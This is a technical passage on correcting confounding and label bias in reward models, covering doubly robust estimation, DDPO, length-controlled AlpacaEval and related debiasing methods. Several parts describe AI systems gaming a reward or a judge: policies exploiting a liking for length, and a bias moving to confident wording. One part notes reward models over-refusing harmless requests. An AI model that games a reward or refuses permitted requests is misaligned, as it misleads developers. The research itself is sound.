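Four variables determine both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The analyst sees only distorted versions of these variables, such as the exponential of half the first one, and uses them to fit a linear outcome model and a logistic propensity model. Both models are wrong but appear to fit well. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and each model's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

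The table gives the results over 1,000 simulated samples of each size, with both models wrong.

| Method | Root mean squared error, 200 people | Root mean squared error, 1,000 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting alone | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Standard doubly robust (AIPW) | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Doubly robust, by weighted regression | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.98 |

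The standard doubly robust estimator did worst, and its error grew with the sample size. A few enormous weights explain the error of 157, but its median error was also the largest, though still below the error of about 10 from making no adjustment. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust estimators, and none of them beat the outcome model alone. When at least one model was right, the standard estimator worked as expected, with errors of 1.75 or less for 1,000 people.

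Bang and Robins's method of adding $1/\hat e$ to the outcome regression failed more badly. When only the propensity model was wrong, its root mean squared error with 1,000 people was about 1,600 because a few samples gave extremely inaccurate estimates. Its median error was just 0.83, so one correct model was enough in most samples.

In *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) traced the standard estimator's extreme errors to two of the 1,000 larger samples. In one, a person whose weight should have been 38.7 was given a weight of 17,068, and the estimate came out at −2,213. With a yes-or-no label, that one weight could have pushed a simple weighting estimate of a share above 1,700%.

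They also argued that the simulation favored the outcome model because its predictions happened to extrapolate well to the people with missing outcomes. To show this, they kept the same population and kinds of wrong model but swapped which outcomes were missing. The table gives the root mean squared errors from their own runs with 1,000 people, again with both models wrong.

| Method | Original simulation | Missing and observed swapped |
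|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Weighting alone, divided by $n$ | 204 | 2.5 |
| Weighting alone, divided by the sum of the weights | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Standard doubly robust (AIPW) | 84 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, by weighted regression | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The outcome model was best the first time and worst the second, and the crudest form of weighting did the reverse. The weighted regression was never the best but did reasonably well both times, which seems a better reason to use it than any theorem that assumes one of the two nuisance models is correct. It uses the inverse propensities as weights when fitting the outcome model, so they never multiply a residual in the final estimate.

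Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, denied picking a favourable example and said they had expected to show the benefits of using two models. They agreed that the outcome model had done well by luck. Its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and these errors roughly cancelled among people with missing outcomes. The errors followed a similar pattern among people with observed outcomes, so the propensities gave little information for correcting them.

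Later work has mostly tried to keep the weights from dominating the estimate. Robins and colleagues recommended "bounded" estimators, whose estimates always stay within the range of possible outcomes. One type adjusts the propensities in essentially the same way as the *StableDR* loss. *Stabilizing the Doubly-Robust Estimators of the Average Treatment Effect under Positivity Violations* (Li, 2020) discusses a stabilisation factor for the same purpose. Kang and Schafer liked another proposal, which uses weighting where propensities are moderate and the outcome model's predictions where propensities are small. None of these methods adds information about people who are almost absent from the data.

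### Can either model be correct for text?

An outcome model for natural text can't be exactly right, because it would have to cover pairs of answers unlike anything in its training data.

The propensity model is more likely to be correct, because it can be correct by design when the developer assigns the comparisons or generates the answers. For VRPO, Ye and colleagues assume that the reference policy is known or very close to the truth. Getting that close is hard for text, because errors multiply across tokens. If an estimated reference policy overstates each token's probability by 1%, it overstates the probability of a 300-token answer by a factor of about 20.

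When the study design doesn't guarantee that either model is correct, a developer can still look for warning signs. The simplest checks are the largest weight and the effective sample size. Kang and Schafer also suggest plotting the outcome model's residuals against the fitted propensities. In a variant of their simulation from Tan's *Comment* (2007), the outcome model explained about 99% of the variance among observed people but failed badly for the rest. The plot showed a clear trend at low propensities, and adding a flexible function of the propensity to the outcome model fixed most of the problem.

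Robins and colleagues propose fitting several models of each type and computing the doubly robust estimate for every pair. The table shows the results for the running example, with the prediction for experts first.

| Propensity model | Outcome model: 0.9 and 0.4 (right) | Outcome model: 0.85 and 0.5 | Outcome model: 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (right) | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.724 |
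| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.800 |

Double robustness makes the estimates constant across the row for the correct propensity model and down the column for the correct outcome model. Without the correct models, the developer would see only the four estimates in the bottom right corner, which range from 0.670 to 0.800 and show that the answer depends on the choice of model. In real data, random error makes the pattern harder to see, especially when the weights vary a lot. The check also can't detect a trait that every model leaves out.

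It makes sense to also test a reward model on data where the usual correlations don't hold, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did. This test set should include bad long answers, good short ones, and comparisons labelled by the kinds of rater who rarely see them.

If these checks fail, the developer can collect more labels of the rare kinds or narrow the target. According to Robins and colleagues, most researchers who face incomplete overlap would estimate the effect only for the people who do overlap. Similarly, a developer could estimate casual raters' preferences only on topics where enough of them supplied labels, and make no claim about other topics.

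## Can doubly robust estimation remove a bias that is in the labels themselves?

The standard estimator can't remove this bias, even with unlimited data and two correct nuisance models. In the running example, 90% of experts and 40% of casual raters choose the long answer, so the average over all raters is 65%. Suppose that if both answers were the same length, 70% of experts and 30% of casual raters would choose that answer, an average of 50%. A developer who thinks length shouldn't matter would then want the two answers to get equal rewards, but the doubly robust estimate is still 0.65, which gives the long answer a reward lead of 0.62.

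The estimator is working as intended, because it targets the average of the choices raters actually make. By that standard, an outcome model that predicts 0.9 and 0.4 is correct.

Double robustness can undo a developer's attempt to remove the bias. Suppose the developer somehow knows the equal-length rates and uses 0.7 and 0.3 as the outcome model. The predictions average 0.50, but the 400 expert labels exceed their predictions by 0.2 on average, and the 100 casual labels exceed theirs by 0.1. With weights of 1.25 and 5 from the correct propensities, these residuals add 100 and 50 votes per 1,000 raters. The estimate returns to 0.65, which includes the bias that the outcome model had left out.

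To get 0.50, the developer has to change the target. For example, the developer could estimate the choices that trusted raters would make, or the choices raters would make between answers of equal length.

### Correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

Suppose a developer has many labels from hurried raters and asks careful raters to judge a random sample of the same comparisons again. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for such data, which uses a small gold-standard sample to measure how errors in cheap predictions affect an estimate. For a simple average, the corrected estimate is

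$$\hat\psi=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Z_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Z_i-\hat Z_i\big)$$

where $\hat Z$ is the cheap label, $Z$ is the trusted one, and only the $n$ comparisons in the second sum have both. If the cheap labels average 0.65, and the trusted labels are 0.15 lower on the sample that has both, the estimate is 0.50.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for data missing completely at random, this is AIPW with the cheap label as the outcome model. Because the sample is random, the correction works no matter how biased the cheap labels are. But the original method has no propensity weights, so the comparisons with trusted labels must come from the same population as the other comparisons.

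The correction removes the bias, but the number of trusted labels limits its precision. Suppose careful and hurried labels agree on 75% of comparisons. With 50 careful labels and an unlimited number of hurried ones, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 55 careful labels alone. If they agreed on less than about 73%, the correction would be less precise than ignoring the hurried labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the hurried labels. The best weight makes the estimate about as precise as one from 69 careful labels alone. Even with that weight, estimating this one choice rate to within three percentage points would take about 770 careful labels.

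### DDPO and DIPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to language models that learn from a large set of AI-labelled comparisons and a small set of human-labelled ones. Their first method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), minimises

$$\hat{\mathcal L}_{\text{DDPO}}=\frac1N\sum_{j}\ell(\hat Z_j,\Delta_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i}w_i\big[\ell(\hat Z_i,\Delta_i)-\ell(Z_i,\Delta_i)\big]$$

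where $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\Delta$ is the first answer's lead in reward, which DPO reads off the language model's probabilities. The first sum is the ordinary loss on the AI labels. The second runs over the human-labelled comparisons, which the AI judge labels too, and estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss.

The AI judge takes the place of the outcome model, and the density ratio $w$ takes the place of the inverse propensity:

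$$w(y,y'\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{AI}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{H}}(y'\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{H}}$ are the policies that generated the answers in the AI-labelled and human-labelled sets. The ratio is needed because a developer may take the human labels from an existing dataset, whose answers came from a different model.

If $g$ is the share of people who would choose the first answer and $\tilde g$ is the chance that the judge does, the large-sample bias of the loss is

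$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{H}}\big[(w-\hat w)(g-\tilde g)\,\Delta\big]$$

where the average is over the human-labelled comparisons. This is again a product of two errors, so it is zero if either the ratio is right or the judge is unbiased.

A wrong ratio can reverse the judge's bias instead of removing it. Suppose the longer answer is padded in half of the AI-labelled comparisons but in 80% of the human-labelled ones. The judge picks the padded answer 80% of the time, and people pick it 50% of the time. Without the ratio, the correction counts padded comparisons 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times too often, and even a flexible reward model learns a choice rate of 0.80 − 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.32, which is biased against padding. With the right ratio of 0.625, the learned rate is 0.50.

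Xia and colleagues also bound how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The bound multiplies the ratio's error by the square root of the rate at which the judge's labels disagree with human labels. Keeping that rate low takes more than an unbiased judge. If 90% of people prefer an answer and the judge picks it at random 90% of the time, the judge is unbiased but disagrees with a randomly chosen person 18% of the time.

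*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to image generators and, like the doubly robust reward loss, uses cross-entropy on a pseudo-label. If one comparison in five has a human label, each human correction gets a weight of five. The pseudo-label is then 5 or −4 when the human and the AI judge disagree, so the loss has the same instability as before.

The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. Like DRPO, it estimates how often a new policy $\pi$ would beat the reference policy. The AI judge compares fresh answers from the two policies, and the method then subtracts an estimate of the judge's error:

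$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(\hat Z_i-Z_i)\big[v(Y_i,Y_i')-v(Y_i',Y_i)\big],\qquad v(a,b)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{H}}(b\mid x)}$$

Its regret bound contains the product of the judge's error and the error in $\pi_{\text{H}}$. The drawback is that the language model has to generate new answers throughout training.

### How well the correction works

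In their main tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad AI judge, then restored the true labels for a random 20% of the comparisons. In two other tests, a weaker AI model supplied the cheap labels and a stronger one stood in for people. The table gives win rates at the lower of two sampling temperatures, measured against the starting model for film reviews and against the dataset's own answers for the other tasks.

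| Method and task | Cheap labels | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | All labels trusted | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, film reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| DDPO, summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| DDPO, dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| DDPO, dialogue | Weaker AI | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |
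| DIPO, film reviews | Random flips | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% | 46% |
| DIPO, summaries | Random flips | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% | 29% |
| DIPO, dialogue | Random flips | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% | 41% |
| DIPO, summaries | Weaker AI | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 21% |

The correction helped every time, but random flips are a poor model of label bias. If 80% of people prefer an answer, flipping 40% of the labels lowers that share to 56% of the labels. If people are evenly split, the labels stay evenly split. Flips therefore weaken every preference without creating a new one, whereas a bias toward longer answers turns an even split into 65% for the longer one. The tests with a weaker AI are closer to the real problem, and the correction closed less of the gap in them.

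DIPO's theoretical advantages didn't appear in these results. On summaries with flipped labels, an uncorrected offline version of the same objective scored 73.1%, slightly more than DIPO. A variant, DIPO+, which gives the trusted labels extra weight, reached 77.6%. None of the tests includes a model trained only on the trusted labels, so they don't measure how much the cheap labels added.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes that baseline and tests reward models directly. The researchers kept the human labels for 5% of a preference dataset, about 3,900 comparisons, and used other reward models to label the rest. According to the paper, the labels from these "teachers" differed from human labels mainly over style, such as verbosity and formatting. The table shows accuracy on held-out human labels.

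| Teacher's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The unbiased correction never did worse than the trusted labels alone, while pooling did much worse with a bad teacher. ABC-Align did best by accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. It applies only a fraction of the correction, ideally

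$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where $B$ is the teacher's bias and $S/n$ is roughly the smallest variance an unbiased correction can have with $n$ trusted labels. In the example with 50 careful labels, $a^*$ is 0.86, which would leave the long answer's share at about 52%. That is a sensible trade for accuracy, but reinforcement learning can exploit even a small remaining taste for length.

The last row is also odd. Its teacher has a randomly initialised output layer and matches people's preferences only half the time, so its labels should carry almost no information about those preferences. ABC-Align's five-point gain over the trusted labels must then come from something else, perhaps a regularising effect on training.

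### From AI judges to hurried raters

Xia and colleagues correct AI judges' labels towards human labels. Their method should also correct hurried raters' labels towards careful raters' labels, because the mathematics doesn't depend on who or what produced the cheap labels. Nobody seems to have tested this.

DDPO would need fairly little change if careful raters judged a random sample of the comparisons that hurried raters had already labelled. DIPO would be harder to adapt, because it needs a hurried rater's judgement on every new answer the language model writes. To supply these judgements, the developer would have to train a model to imitate the hurried raters, and keep that model's training data separate from the comparisons used for the correction.

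The careful raters also need to include the right mix of experts and casual raters. Suppose careful raters ignore length, so 70% of careful experts and 30% of careful casual raters choose the first answer. If only experts judge carefully, the corrected estimate is 0.70, which is further from 0.50 than the original 0.65. The developer would have fixed the label bias but made the confounding worse. Recording expertise and weighting the careful labels by it would solve this, but only if some casual raters also judge carefully.

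It is also hard to know which labels to trust. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work at three quality levels, which the researchers created by varying the prompts. The lawyers' pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Their scores on detailed rubrics matched it 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long. Slower, more structured judgements are therefore not necessarily better. Yang and colleagues also warn that raters can agree because they respond to the same surface cues. They value the lawyers' time at about $48,500 for 3,069 judgements, or roughly $16 each.

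### The choice at equal length

The other target doesn't require trusted raters. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what an AI judge would prefer if two models' outputs had the same length. It treats length as a mediator and holds it fixed, which gives what statisticians call a controlled direct effect.

The most reliable way to estimate it is to rewrite the answers to equal length without changing their content and show them to people. In the running example, suppose a developer shows the equal-length version to a random half of the raters who label the comparison. An expert has a 0.4 chance of labelling that version, and a casual rater has a 0.1 chance. Out of 1,000 raters, 200 experts label it, of whom 140 choose the first answer, and 50 casual raters label it, of whom 15 choose the first answer. The raw share is 62%. Weighting each vote by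 the inverse of the rater's chance of labelling gives 140 × 2.5 + 15 × 10 = 500 votes out of 1,000, which is the 50% the developer wants.

| | Raters who labelled | All raters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as written | 80% | 65% |
| Answers at equal length | 62% | 50% |

The developer needs weighting to correct for who labelled and rewriting to correct for length. AIPW works here too. The outcome model predicts choices between responses of equal length, and the propensity is the chance that the equal-length version is labelled.

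Without rewriting, the developer has to rely on natural differences in length, which requires much stronger assumptions. The dataset must record everything that affects both the difference in length and the choice, such as the topic and each answer's correctness and completeness. Assigning comparisons to raters at random doesn't help, because it doesn't make an answer's length independent of its content.

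Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with one term each for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero. This method uses an outcome model without propensity weights, so its estimate will be wrong if the regression is wrong. The adjustment did make the benchmark much harder to game. When they prompted one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

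The regression also needs overlap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that each model must produce some long and some short answers, and that the benchmark doesn't check this. Dubois and colleagues showed the risk by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, sparing only good ones about as long as the baseline's. A plain regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large length effects reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The same error could occur in a reward model if nearly all the short answers in its training data were bad.

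### Quality that works through length

Holding length fixed removes some real differences in quality along with the preference for padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer, which usually grows with length. Comparing answers of equal length keeps differences in desirability but removes much of the difference in information.

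In the earlier example, every useful point took 50 words, so two answers of equal length always contained the same number of points. The equal-length target would then give no credit for three extra points, even if raters cared only about them.

Rewriting the answers to equal length doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a long medical answer includes a warning about side effects that the short one leaves out. The developer can delete the warning, pad the short answer, or keep the warning and compress everything else. Raters might split evenly if the warning is deleted, but still prefer the answer with the warning after either of the other changes. The developer must therefore specify what else may change along with length before "equal length" is a clear target.

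*One Bias After Another* avoids some of this with a narrower standard, that verbosity alone shouldn't make an incorrect answer win. By that standard, several recent reward models overcorrect. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and the models now pick the correct answer less often when it is verbose.

### Is a liking for length an error?

Researchers disagree about whether a preference for longer answers is an error, and preference data can't settle the question. The case for calling it an error is strongest when raters use length as a shortcut because they haven't read both answers, and it is also strong when a language model can raise its score by adding words that tell the reader nothing. AlpacaEval originally didn't control for length because people showed biases similar to the AI judge's in the data its creators analysed. Dubois and colleagues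 say that AI systems later exploited the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on human raters.

The length adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence is modest (p = 0.07). This suggests that the AI judge's ratings favored longer answers more than people do. It doesn't show that people are wrong to prefer longer answers, because the comparison used human votes as the standard.

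However, people may prefer longer answers because they are more informative or easier to follow, and removing that preference can do harm. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to reinforcement learning, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. They think the training pressure moved from length to confident wording, so the shorter answers may not have directly caused the drop in accuracy.

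*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) takes a third position, that many questions have no single right length. Its researchers trained a model to follow length instructions and found that changing the requested length moved even the length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. They argue for stating the desired length in the prompt. In reward learning, length would then be part of the request, so a long answer would gain reward if the user wanted detail and lose it if the user wanted one sentence.

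The choice between the two targets depends partly on this disagreement. With trusted labels, careful raters decide the question, and they can reward a long answer for its warning about side effects while ignoring its padding. With the equal-length target, the developer decides it in advance, which makes sense if padding sways even careful raters. A developer could learn more by giving a random half of the raters extra time and asking them to check each answer's claims. If these raters favor length less than the others do, the preference was at least partly a shortcut. If they don't, a developer who calls the preference an error is overruling people who have read both answers closely.

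## How does it compare with methods that target length and style directly?

Most methods for reducing length and style bias don't account for which rater labelled which example. They try to change which features of an answer earn reward. They address bias in the labels and the correlation between length and quality, whereas a doubly robust reward loss addresses confounding by recorded rater traits and rests on a different assumption.

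| Approach | What it changes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust loss | The training label of each comparison | Recorded traits explain who labels what, and one nuisance model is right |
| Counterfactual rewrites | Adds edited answers to the training data | A language model knows which qualities matter and can edit one without changing much else |
| Reweighting training pairs | The weight of each comparison | A benchmark captures the behaviour the developer wants |
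| Separating features | The representation of the text that earns reward | Wanted and unwanted features can be pulled apart |
| Correction after training | Some activations inside the reward model | Those neurons carry the bias and little else |
| Reasons from raters | Adds a stated reason to each label | The stated reason is the real one |

### Changing the training data

If every useful point in a dataset comes with 50 extra words, you can't tell from the labels whether raters want the points or the words. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a method called Crome. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that matter, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The original and the rewrite form a new training comparison, with the better version labelled the winner. Crome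 also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Because neither answer helps with that question, the reward model learns not to favour one for its length or polish.

On 1,105 benchmark comparisons where the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter, Crome was right 83% of the time and an ordinary reward model 65%. Its accuracy on the full benchmark also rose, from 81.2% to 87.8%, so the improvement wasn't just a bias toward short answers. But a language model trained with Crome wrote answers only about 4% shorter than one trained with the ordinary reward model. ODIN, an older method that learns separate scores for quality and length, cut the average length by almost half, but its win rate fell from 77.7% to 38.5%, and even its length-controlled win rate fell from 52.4% to 41.5%.

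Crome depends on the language model's list of qualities. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the list with superficial features such as emoji and formatting, accuracy dropped sharply. Crome also keeps the original labels, so if experts supplied most of the labels on technical questions, the reward model would still learn mainly from experts.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep the answers as they are and change how much each training pair counts. They first train an ordinary reward model and sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. If a training pair's loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on some benchmark questions, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on those questions. The covariance between the two losses measures this effect, which they call a susceptibility. They then choose a target change in the benchmark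 losses, $d\mu$, and work backwards to the weights:

$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,\big(\hat\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu\big)_j$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the weight of pair $j$, $\hat\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities, $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Finally, they retrain the reward model with these weights.

The benchmark was RM-Bench, which presents each answer in a short, a detailed and a heavily formatted version. In the Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Hard ones the wrong answer does, and in the Normal ones the styles match. The table shows accuracy before and after reweighting. (The top row also includes requests that a model should refuse.)

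| Comparisons | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The target deliberately includes some loss on Easy, since a model that ignored style would do about equally well on Easy and Hard. On Chat, the two scores end up close to equal. The correction hardly changes Code and goes much too far on harmless requests, so a single average hides both problems.

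Wang and colleagues traced most of the overshoot to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. Reweighting had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 shrank the drop from 44 points to 13. Setting separate targets for each domain shrank the drop to 1.7 points, but increased the loss of accuracy on a second benchmark from 1.4 to 4.3 points.

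Doubly robust losses also use weights, but those weights depend on how likely each kind of rater was to label the comparison, not on the developer's view of length. Patterning chooses weights to produce the result the developer wants. It gave 5.3% of the pairs negative weights, which Wang and colleagues implemented by swapping the winner and the loser.

### Changing the reward model's view of the text

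*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors, and computes the reward only from the causal ones. During training, another part of the network is trained to predict the reward from the non-causal factors, while the representation is adjusted to make that prediction harder. This should keep useful information out of the factors that the reward doesn't use. But if raters favor length for its own sake, length also predicts their choices, so this pressure alone would tend to push length into the causal factors, and the method needs something else to keep it out.

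In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove when such a separation is possible. If the developer names the unwanted feature, their method keeps only the underlying features that are statistically independent of it. This requirement is strict enough to exclude useful features. For example, if every useful point takes 50 words, the number of points depends on length, so the method would discard both.

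If the developer can't name the unwanted feature, the theory relies on comparing raters and keeping only the features they all respond to. This works only if every rater cares about all the wanted features and no unwanted feature influences everyone. Otherwise, it would keep a preference for length that all raters share, or discard a sensible preference that only experts hold.

Their text experiments used the version with a named feature. In one, they added "Yes, you are right." to training answers so that the phrase usually appeared in the preferred one, then varied how often it did so in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was right 63% of the time, while an ordinary one was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

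CIRM, a method from Shinoda and colleagues, needs no retraining. It finds the neurons whose activity most closely tracks five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM fixes these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values.

CIRM had only a small effect on RM-Bench. Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other, FsfairX. A simpler correction, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend, raised FsfairX's Hard accuracy to 80.1% but cut its Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%, reversing the bias instead of removing it. CIRM avoids this reversal mostly by changing little, although language models trained on its judgements improved their length-controlled win rates by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

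### Asking raters for reasons

A rater who says "I chose this answer because it warns about side effects" provides information that the choice alone doesn't. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such reasons in a method called ReCouPLe. A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward model represents each option as a vector $\phi$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

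$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the first part explain the choice. The stricter version also pushes the two options towards equal rewards on the remainder, so features unrelated to the reason can't determine the outcome of the comparison.

ReCouPLe's tests used simulated robots, with computer-generated choices and reasons. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each training task the larger cube always had the same colour. When the colours were swapped, ReCouPLe's reward model was right 82% of the time on the picking task, compared with 54% to 62% for the alternatives. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it was right 78% of the time.

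ReCouPLe probably has more trouble with answers to questions. A rater who skims two answers and picks the longer one may sincerely say it was more thorough. ReCouPLe would then strengthen the bias toward longer answers, because it treats the stated reason as the cause of the choice.

### Measuring what length is worth to a reward model

Whichever method a developer uses, it helps to know how much length still raises the reward. One way to measure this is to have a language model shorten an answer and see how much its score falls. But rewriting changes other things, such as typos and awkward phrasing, which may also affect the score.

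RATE (rewrite-based attribute treatment estimators), which Reber and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to rewrite each answer twice. It turns a long answer into a short one, then the short one back into a long one, and compares the two rewrites. The side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel because both versions have them.

Suppose length is really worth 0.7 points of reward, and the polish that comes with any rewrite is worth 0.5.

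| Original answer | Score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Estimate from one rewrite | RATE's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3.0 | 2.8 (short) | 3.5 (long) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Short | 2.3 | 3.5 (long) | 2.8 (short) | 1.2 | 0.7 |

A single rewrite also polishes the answer, which hides most of the effect of length when the original is long and exaggerates it when the original is short. RATE estimates the effect correctly in both cases as long as the side effects of rewriting are the same in each direction and simply add to the score. Its estimate would be wrong if the language model added new facts whenever it lengthened an answer, because the estimate would include the value of those facts.

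A developer could apply RATE to a reward model before and after a doubly robust correction, but shouldn't expect the effect of length to disappear. In the running example, the raters who labelled the comparison favoured the long answer by 1.39 as written and by 0.49 at equal length, so length accounted for 0.90. Among all raters, the leads are 0.62 and 0, so length accounts for 0.62. A successful correction for confounding would lower RATE's estimate from 0.90 to 0.62, and the remaining 0.62 is the raters' own taste for length. A correction that targets the choice at equal length should bring the estimate to zero.

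### When one bias replaces another

Reducing the reward for length can make other biases worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened answers but lowered accuracy on factual questions and made the language model more confident. Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed these problems.

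A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose answers vary in length and confidence, both in standard deviations, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedging takes words. If both features follow a normal distribution and the reward is linear in them, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the reference policy changes their averages by

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,g$$

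where $g$ contains the reward for each feature and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. With $\beta=1$ and a reward of 1 for each feature, length and confidence both rise by 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. The reward model likes confidence no more than before, but the reward for length no longer holds it back.

Shinoda and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. They further trained an instruction-tuned language model using one reward model with a length penalty, and its answers became about 10% shorter than before this training. The answers averaged 0.66 exclamation marks each, compared with 0.50 without the penalty.

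Overcorrection is a separate problem, in which the fix removes something useful. *One Bias After Another* found it in several recent reward models, and summary statistics can hide it. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before the correction.

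They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful fix from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true rewards. In the proof, changing only the starting language model changes the outcome, even though the reward model and test data stay the same. The remedy is to optimise a language model against the corrected reward, then measure both the quality of its answers and features that the fix didn't target. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to rule out both failures.

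### Would a doubly robust correction have the same weakness?

A doubly robust loss is less likely to overcorrect because it doesn't target a particular feature. It moves the rewards for length, confidence and everything else towards the average rater's. If one nuisance model is right and the reward model is flexible enough, the loss doesn't systematically push them past that point.

Substitution can still happen. In the calculation above, suppose a correction for confounding rightly lowers the reward for length from 1.39 to 0.62 and leaves the reward for confidence at 1. Confidence then rises by 0.69 instead of 0.31. This is what raters want if they value confidence after careful thought, but if they mistake it for accuracy, removing the confounding has made a label bias more harmful.

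How doubly robust estimation compares depends on what it estimates. Estimating which answer people would choose if both were the same length corrects only for length, so it has the same weakness as a length penalty. Trusted labels can correct several biases at once, but only those that careful raters resist. The impossibility proof also applies to a doubly robust estimate of a reward model's loss, because that loss is scored on a fixed set of answers. DRPO's estimated win rate is closer to what a developer needs because it measures the new policy's answers, but it doesn't show which features changed.

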